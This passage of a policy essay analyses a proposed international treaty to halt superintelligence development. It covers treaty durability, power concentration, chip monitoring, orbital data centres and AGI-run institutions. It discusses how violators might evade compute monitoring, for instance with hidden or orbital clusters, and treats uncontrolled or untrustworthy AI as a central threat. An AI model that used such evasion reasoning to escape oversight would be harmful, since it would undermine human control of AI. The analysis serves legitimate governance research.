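The debate about AI in particular is older. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) responded to people who thought regulation would fail because countries compete, and who cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. It set out ways in which software as capable as skilled humans differs from nuclear weapons. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong argued that countries have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because merely developing AI could endanger everyone. But they also argued that an agreement would be harder to enforce, because AI research requires only skilled people and computers, and verification would mean "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both.

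AI training has since moved into enormous data centres, which has made the hardware easier to watch than Shulman and Armstrong expected, but their worry about monitoring people still applies to restrictions on research.

They also suggested that if early AI systems gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those countries could use the systems to impose safety rules on everyone and then proceed slowly. This would resolve the enforcement dilemma by creating something very close to a singleton. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* favours global governance in the long run, by a "Leviathan or singleton", because national governments have reduced violence within their borders. But those governments have ranged from democracies to dictatorships, and people under the worst ones could at least try to flee to another country.

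### Would narrow powers stay narrow?

Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice because it enforced only a few background rules. Nobody could stop it from doing more, however. A treaty body with narrow legal powers could be in a similar position if its practical powers were broad. Three of its practical powers could plausibly grow.

A key holder could abuse the power to switch off chips even in a dispute about trade or territory, because the same chips may run banks, hospitals and armies. The draft treaty would also give the technical staff some control over where the AI industry operates. Every transfer of AI chips would need their approval, normally with 14 days' notice, and they could order countries to move chips into fewer sites. Each site may also have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights, so that inspectors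 can reach it.

Chip licences could also become a tax. At a hypothetical ten cents per H100-hour, 20 million H100-equivalents running all year would bring in about $17.5 billion, roughly a hundred times what nuclear safeguards cost a year in the early 2020s. A body with that much income wouldn't depend on the Council for its budget, so it would be harder to restrain.

The regime would also put researchers under surveillance. Under Article IX of the earlier MIRI text, auditors would work inside selected organisations, including some that used to do AI research and some whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted work. They would report to the Executive Council, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential. The number of people affected would depend on definitions that officials could stretch. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad,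 and want to make clear that it excludes spellcheckers and image recognition. They also expect that the restrictions may eventually cover other approaches to AI, because a ban on one method would encourage researchers to find another. Widening the restrictions is a sensible precaution against evasion, but it also gives the body a reason to keep expanding its powers.

The last is control of the most capable permitted AI. The technical staff could demand copies of monitored models, and over time this could give them an unrivalled collection of the world's new AI. They would also share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, so the two governments would learn a lot about everyone else's work. Bostrom suggests that a global authority enforcing a nuclear ban might keep some bombs as protection against anyone who tried to build their own. An AI regime could use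 the same reasoning to keep a stronger model than it allowed anyone else to have. If that model were a controlled superintelligence, the regime would probably have both of Bostrom's powers, regardless of its charter.

The powers would not necessarily grow. The IAEA has inspected nuclear plants for decades without coming to rule the countries that own them. But it has no army and can't switch off a power station, so its record is weak evidence of how a body that could shut down a country's computers would behave.

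If a narrow regime turned bad, some of the usual protections against bad government would survive. Bostrom points out that a badly run country may lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them or learn from their example. A world with one government would lose all these protections. Under a regime confined to AI, people could still leave a bad country for a better one, but a researcher couldn't escape the research ban by moving abroad. If the regime banned something harmless by mistake, no country would be free to show that it was safe.

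### Which path concentrates power more?

Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race would concentrate power even more. They expect that without a treaty a private company, perhaps working with a government, would build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company kept control, perhaps one to ten people would hold that power. According to AI Frontiers, supporters of the mutual sabotage proposal similarly worry that a race could end in an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

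This comparison is most persuasive to readers who are optimistic about controlling superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all controlled superintelligences would lead to a lasting dictatorship. If the winner of the race has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, the risk of dictatorship is 45 per cent. If the chance of control is only 10 per cent, that risk falls to 5 per cent, because by far the most likely result is a superintelligence that nobody controls. Scher and colleagues are closer to the pessimistic view. For someone who shares it, the main reason for the treaty is survival, and the risk of dictatorship adds little to the case.

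The comparison also covers only two paths. A looser treaty might avoid the race with less surveillance, though the models it allowed would pose more risk. The proposed plan may itself end with a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. More governments would watch that project than would watch a private company, but whoever directed it could still gain extraordinary power. The halt would give governments time to decide who should direct it, but it wouldn't ensure that they chose well.

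Scher and colleagues want not only shared control among countries but also narrow legal powers and transparency. For example, the draft lets the Council recall the Director-General, bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility, and requires a log of who has looked at sensitive training data.

Such rules help against careless or dishonest officials. If the authority decided to ignore its own charter, members would need physical means of resistance, such as separate armies, control of the budget, and shutdown keys that no one can use alone. But a great power could use the same means to resist a justified order, so the safeguards that best protect countries from the regime also leave it unable to stop its strongest members.

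The vetoes protect the United States and China from each other, but they wouldn't protect other countries from the two acting together. Negotiators could reduce this danger by giving a group of smaller countries a veto over any new power for the Council, while leaving it free to enforce the rules everyone had already accepted. Emergency changes would still need some quick procedure, and officials could get around the veto by describing an expansion as a new interpretation of an old rule. Independent judges might help settle disputes over such interpretations, if Washington and Beijing obeyed them.

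### Words and facts

People who agree on what the treaty says, who holds the keys and how each government would behave could still disagree about whether the regime is a singleton. Some might argue that it is, because Bostrom's example of a moral code shows that a singleton doesn't need a ruler. Others might argue that it doesn't meet his definition, because it covers only AI and can't raise taxes or redraw borders. More evidence wouldn't settle this disagreement, and the answer doesn't affect the risk of superintelligence or tyranny.

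Whether the regime would involve a "sovereign" also depends on the definition. Even a very strong AI regime could work without an authority that has the final say on everything. But a regime able to stop a determined superpower would count as a sovereign if the word includes an authority that can force any state to obey on one vital subject.

The rest of the dispute is about facts. One question is whether leaders in Washington and Beijing would fear losing control enough to hold back without a stronger power above them. Another is whether either country could defeat all the others combined if it changed its mind. A third is how few chips a dangerous project will need, which determines whether inspectors can monitor data centres or have to monitor people. Evidence about algorithms can help estimate the number of chips. It is much harder to predict what a superpower would do if it believed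 it could safely build superintelligence and the rest of the world opposed it, because no government has yet been in that position.

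## Could the regime last indefinitely?

Even a treaty with no end date will eventually fail if it has the same chance of failing every year, however small that chance is. Failure here means that somebody builds an uncontrolled superintelligence. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the regime has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the chances are 90 per cent for a century and 37 per cent for a millennium.

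If h₁ is the risk in the first year, h₂ the risk in the second and so on, the chance of surviving every year is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

When the yearly risks of failure (h₁, h₂, h₃, …) are small, the regime's chance of surviving is close to e^−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …). The regime can last for ever only if the yearly risk falls fast enough to keep that sum finite.

For example, suppose the risk of the regime failing is 1 per cent a year for ten years, 0.5 per cent a year for the next ten, and keeps halving every decade. The risks for each decade are then 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which never add up to more than 0.2, so the chance of lasting for ever is about e^−0.2, or 82 per cent. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and falls more slowly, to half that level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, the sum grows without limit and the chance of lasting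 for ever is zero.

| Yearly risk | Lasts a century | Lasts a millennium | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, falling to a half after 100 years, a third after 200 | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade until it reaches 0.01% | 82% | 75% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade without end | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The fourth row would be acceptable to most people. A regime with a three-in-four chance of lasting a thousand years would be far more durable than any government today, even though it would eventually fail. But most of the risk in that row comes in the first few decades, so the regime has to improve quickly while it is new.

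The treaty's collapse wouldn't immediately mean failure in this sense, because governments might restore it in time. If the treaty had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and governments restored it in time after three out of four collapses, the yearly risk of failure from collapse would be 0.5 per cent. The regime could also fail if someone evaded the treaty while it was still in force.

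### How arms treaties have ended or endured

| Treaty | In force | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 6 months | The United States left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | 3 months | Still in force, after a huge secret violation |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 6 months | The United States left, accusing Russia of cheating |
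| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | 90 days | Still in force, with some violations |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 3 months | Expired without a replacement |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither country would need ever more missiles if the other couldn't shield itself. President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal in December 2001 because he wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states. The treaty ended because the United States had come to see its interests differently, which inspections could not have prevented.

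The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States made the accusation public in 2014, and Russia denied it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the banned missiles.

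New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia later offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it got no answer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant explains that the United States didn't want to limit its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months passed without a new treaty.

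The two conventions are still in force, but members have violated both. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, but international investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to create it, then ran a secret germ-weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention survived because nobody used biological weapons in a major war. A treaty against superintelligence could hardly count on surviving a violation of that size.

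Both conventions cover weapons that nuclear-armed states can manage without and that most people find disgusting. Nearly every country belongs to them, so members have few rivals outside. The agreements that ended covered weapons that the great powers still valued. A ban on superintelligence would resemble the two conventions if leaders thought nobody could control a superintelligence. If they came to think that somebody could, it would be more like the agreements that ended.

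By the end of 2026, the five treaties had been in force for a combined total of about 157 years, and three had ended, a rate of 1.9 per cent a year. At that rate, a treaty would have a 15 per cent chance of lasting a century. Five treaties are too few for a reliable estimate, and New START expired on schedule. But the yearly risk of ending would have to be about twenty times lower for the treaty to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century.

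In a larger study, *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members, and departures tended to encourage more departures. They concluded that nationalism was not the main cause. Most of those organisations can continue after losing a member, but the AI treaty would not survive the departure of the United States or China.

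### What an exit clause changes

Arms treaties of "unlimited duration" usually have an exit clause like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets each government decide whether its supreme interests are in enough danger to justify leaving. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, more than any of the five treaties above.

Leaving out the exit clause wouldn't make the treaty permanent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't provide for it, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, but a country strong enough to race for superintelligence is strong enough to ignore a court. Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty they could never leave, and a member that wanted to leave might cheat secretly because it had no lawful way out. An exit clause with a long notice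 period would at least encourage that member to announce that it planned to leave.

The opposite choice, a fixed term, means the treaty ends unless the parties agree on something new. New START had a fixed term, whereas the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stayed in force until someone acted to end it. A regime meant to last should continue by default, even if governments review it every few years.

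### What could lower or raise the risk

The yearly risk that the regime fails could decline for several reasons. Inspectors would get better at their work, and officials would learn to recognise false alarms. If governments closed the advanced chip factories, hidden clusters would gradually break down. Fewer people would know how to build the largest models. After a few decades, companies and armed forces might also have built their operations around permitted AI, so they would gain less by breaking the ban.

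A long record of success would also be statistical evidence that the regime is sturdy. Suppose that, at the start, it is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of failure, or fragile, with a 2 per cent risk. A sturdy regime has a 95 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, and a fragile one has a 36 per cent chance. If the regime lasts that long, the probability that it is sturdy rises from 50 to 72 per cent, and the best estimate of its yearly risk falls from about 1.05 to 0.63 per cent, even though the regime itself has not changed. Further survival can bring the estimate closer to 0.1 per cent, but never below it.

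Algorithmic progress is the biggest reason the risk could rise, because it would let violators work with fewer chips. Success can also weaken political support. The officials who sign the treaty would do so because they feared superintelligence, but later generations, having grown up without a disaster, might see only that they were missing out on the medicines and wealth more advanced AI could have provided.

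New powers may also emerge. A ban designed around Washington and Beijing would have to be redesigned if India or some future federation had as much computing power as either of them. The treaties above ran into this problem when China's growing arsenal made American officials less willing to accept limits shared only with Russia.

These changes won't necessarily cancel out. Better inspections could lower the chance of a small violation while a shift in global power raised the chance of a large one. The regime can last forever only if the total risk falls, and that requires every important source of danger to shrink fast enough.

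### Computers in orbit

A long-lived regime would also have to cover computers wherever people put them. The nearest-term example is the orbital data centre, a group of satellites that carry AI chips and run on solar power.

Data centers in space were still a research project in December 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* that Google launched its first test satellite on 1 October and plans a year of experiments with it. The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips, and its solar panels produce about one kilowatt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. That isn't enough to power two H100s. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. It thinks clusters in space could become feasible around 2035 if launch costs fall to about $200 per kilogram. They are now between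 $1,500 and $2,900.

SpaceX's plans are far larger. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised it to launch up to a million computing satellites, as Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?*. The company must have the first one in service by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035 and all of them by November 2040. If it misses the deadlines, it loses the authorisation, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). SpaceX has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit today. Amazon, a competitor, suggested that launching a million could take centuries. A US government watchdog warned in April about collisions and the difficulty of shedding heat in space.

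Even a modest computing cluster in orbit could exceed the MIRI draft's limits. Google's long-term design is a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of each other and linked by lasers. If each satellite carried four chips as fast as an H100, the cluster would have 324, about twenty times the number the draft allows without monitoring. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips would take about three months to reach the amount of computation at which the draft bans training.

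Inspectors couldn't visit such a cluster, let alone within the 24 hours the draft allows for a challenge inspection. Destroying it could scatter debris that threatened everyone else's satellites. But a cluster in orbit would be hard to hide, because rocket launches are conspicuous and other countries track satellites with radar and telescopes. The size of the solar panels also limits how much computing a satellite can do. A treaty could require inspectors to examine and seal every computer before launch. Once a computer was in orbit, its owner would find it very hard to open it and tamper with its locks. The hardware also wears out. Google tested its chips with the radiation dose they would receive in five years.

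The rule would have to be in place before the satellites were launched, because adding network taps to 100,000 of them afterwards would be hard. It would protect the regime only while rockets and chips came from Earth. Bostrom notes that a world government wouldn't be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A colony with its own chip factory would be a new great power that had never signed the treaty. No such colony is close in 2026, but a regime meant to last for centuries would need a plan for one.

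### Institutions run by AI

Human institutions change because founders die, successors want different things, and officials find new meanings in old rules. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can, would make far more stable institutions possible. The main steps are:

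1. Computers can preserve a detailed description of an institution's aims almost perfectly, by keeping many copies and correcting errors as they appear.
2. An AGI is itself data, so people could also preserve the systems they trusted at the start. Later on, the institution could restart an original copy and ask whether its current decisions still served the original aims.
3. AGI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the institution wouldn't depend on people who might rebel or lose interest.
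4. By spreading its hardware across many places, the institution could recover from local disasters.
5. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly claim that this is feasible, and much less that it is likely. If they are right, this is the most plausible way to keep the yearly risk falling indefinitely, because it removes succession and forgetfulness, two of the main reasons institutions decay. Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might be perpetually stable also depends on future security technology.

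In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He could point only to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but several of its assumptions are hard to meet.

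Error correction keeps a file unchanged, including any mistakes already in it. If the founders misdescribed their aims, or trained an AI that misunderstood them, the institution would preserve that mistake. Having many copies check each other wouldn't catch a mistake they all share. If three different systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging a case, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With three identical copies, the chance would still be 1 per cent, because all three would make the same mistake. The institution would therefore need varied systems, but variety makes it harder to be sure that they all share the founders' aims.

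The last step is as politically demanding as the treaty itself. The United States and China would have to create a body that could defeat either of them, and trust an AI to run it. If they were willing to do that, much of the enforcement problem would already be solved. They might also fear making a permanent mistake. They could reduce this risk by specifying when the body should change its rules or shut itself down, provided that the AI interpreted those instructions correctly.

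The argument also assumes a trustworthy AGI, which nobody yet knows how to build. A government that could build one to enforce the ban would have solved much of the problem that made the ban necessary. Scher and colleagues also intend their treaty to stop AI progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, so it would forbid many of the systems that could enforce it indefinitely.

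Weaker, permitted AI models could still help by searching satellite images or comparing sales records, with people checking the results. That might lower the yearly risk, but human governments would remain in charge and could still change their minds. Lock-in might therefore keep the world safe once trustworthy AI exists, but it doesn't help during the decades before that.

### A halt that ends

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. That goal is much easier to reach than permanent prevention, but they acknowledge that lasting as long as necessary "may not be practical". The table shows how low a regime's constant yearly risk of failure has to be for a 90 per cent chance of lasting various lengths of time. It also shows how likely the regime would be to last that long if its yearly risk were 1.9 per cent, the figure from the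 five arms treaties.

| Length of halt | Highest yearly risk for a 90% chance | Chance of lasting at 1.9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1% | 91% |
| 20 years | 0.5% | 68% |
| 50 years | 0.2% | 38% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 15% |
| 1,000 years | 0.01% | Almost none |

Keeping a treaty in force for twenty years is difficult but has precedent, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted almost thirty. Keeping one in force for a thousand years with the same overall risk of failure requires a yearly risk fifty times lower. Governments also have less reason to cheat on a temporary halt, because they are postponing the benefits of superintelligence instead of giving them up. A shorter halt also leaves less time for better algorithms to make the compute limits less effective.

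The length of the halt depends on research into making AI safe. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for one lasting decades. Some AI companies hope to speed up safety research by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, partly because early AGI systems might be untrustworthy.

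The race between safety research and the regime's decay has a simple approximate form. If there is a chance s each year that researchers meet the conditions for lifting the halt, and a chance h that the regime fails, the chance of reaching a safe end is

s / (s + h)

With s at 5 per cent, safety research takes twenty years on average. The halt then has an 83 per cent chance of ending safely if h is 1 per cent, and a 63 per cent chance if h is 3 per cent. Doubling s has the same effect as halving h, so speeding up the research helps as much as strengthening the regime. But if the problem has no solution, s is zero, and a halt designed to be temporary would have to be permanent.

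The treaty would affect s as well as h. Researchers could still study existing models and ask for exemptions for safety tests, but they couldn't freely build the more capable systems whose behaviour worries people most. Some safety problems may appear only in those systems, so a strict halt could slow the research meant to make ending the halt safe.

If the halt is planned to end, governments may disagree about whether researchers have met the conditions for ending it, especially if one government expects to benefit more than the others. Each might also secretly prepare for the end of the halt. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the treaty and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. A leader who suspected such a project could be tempted to abandon the treaty long before anyone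 had shown that superintelligence was safe.

Governments would still need a regime after they lifted the halt. But if the conditions for lifting it had been met honestly, they would by then have reliable AI to help with inspection and defence, so the treaty's human institutions would only have to last until that AI was available.
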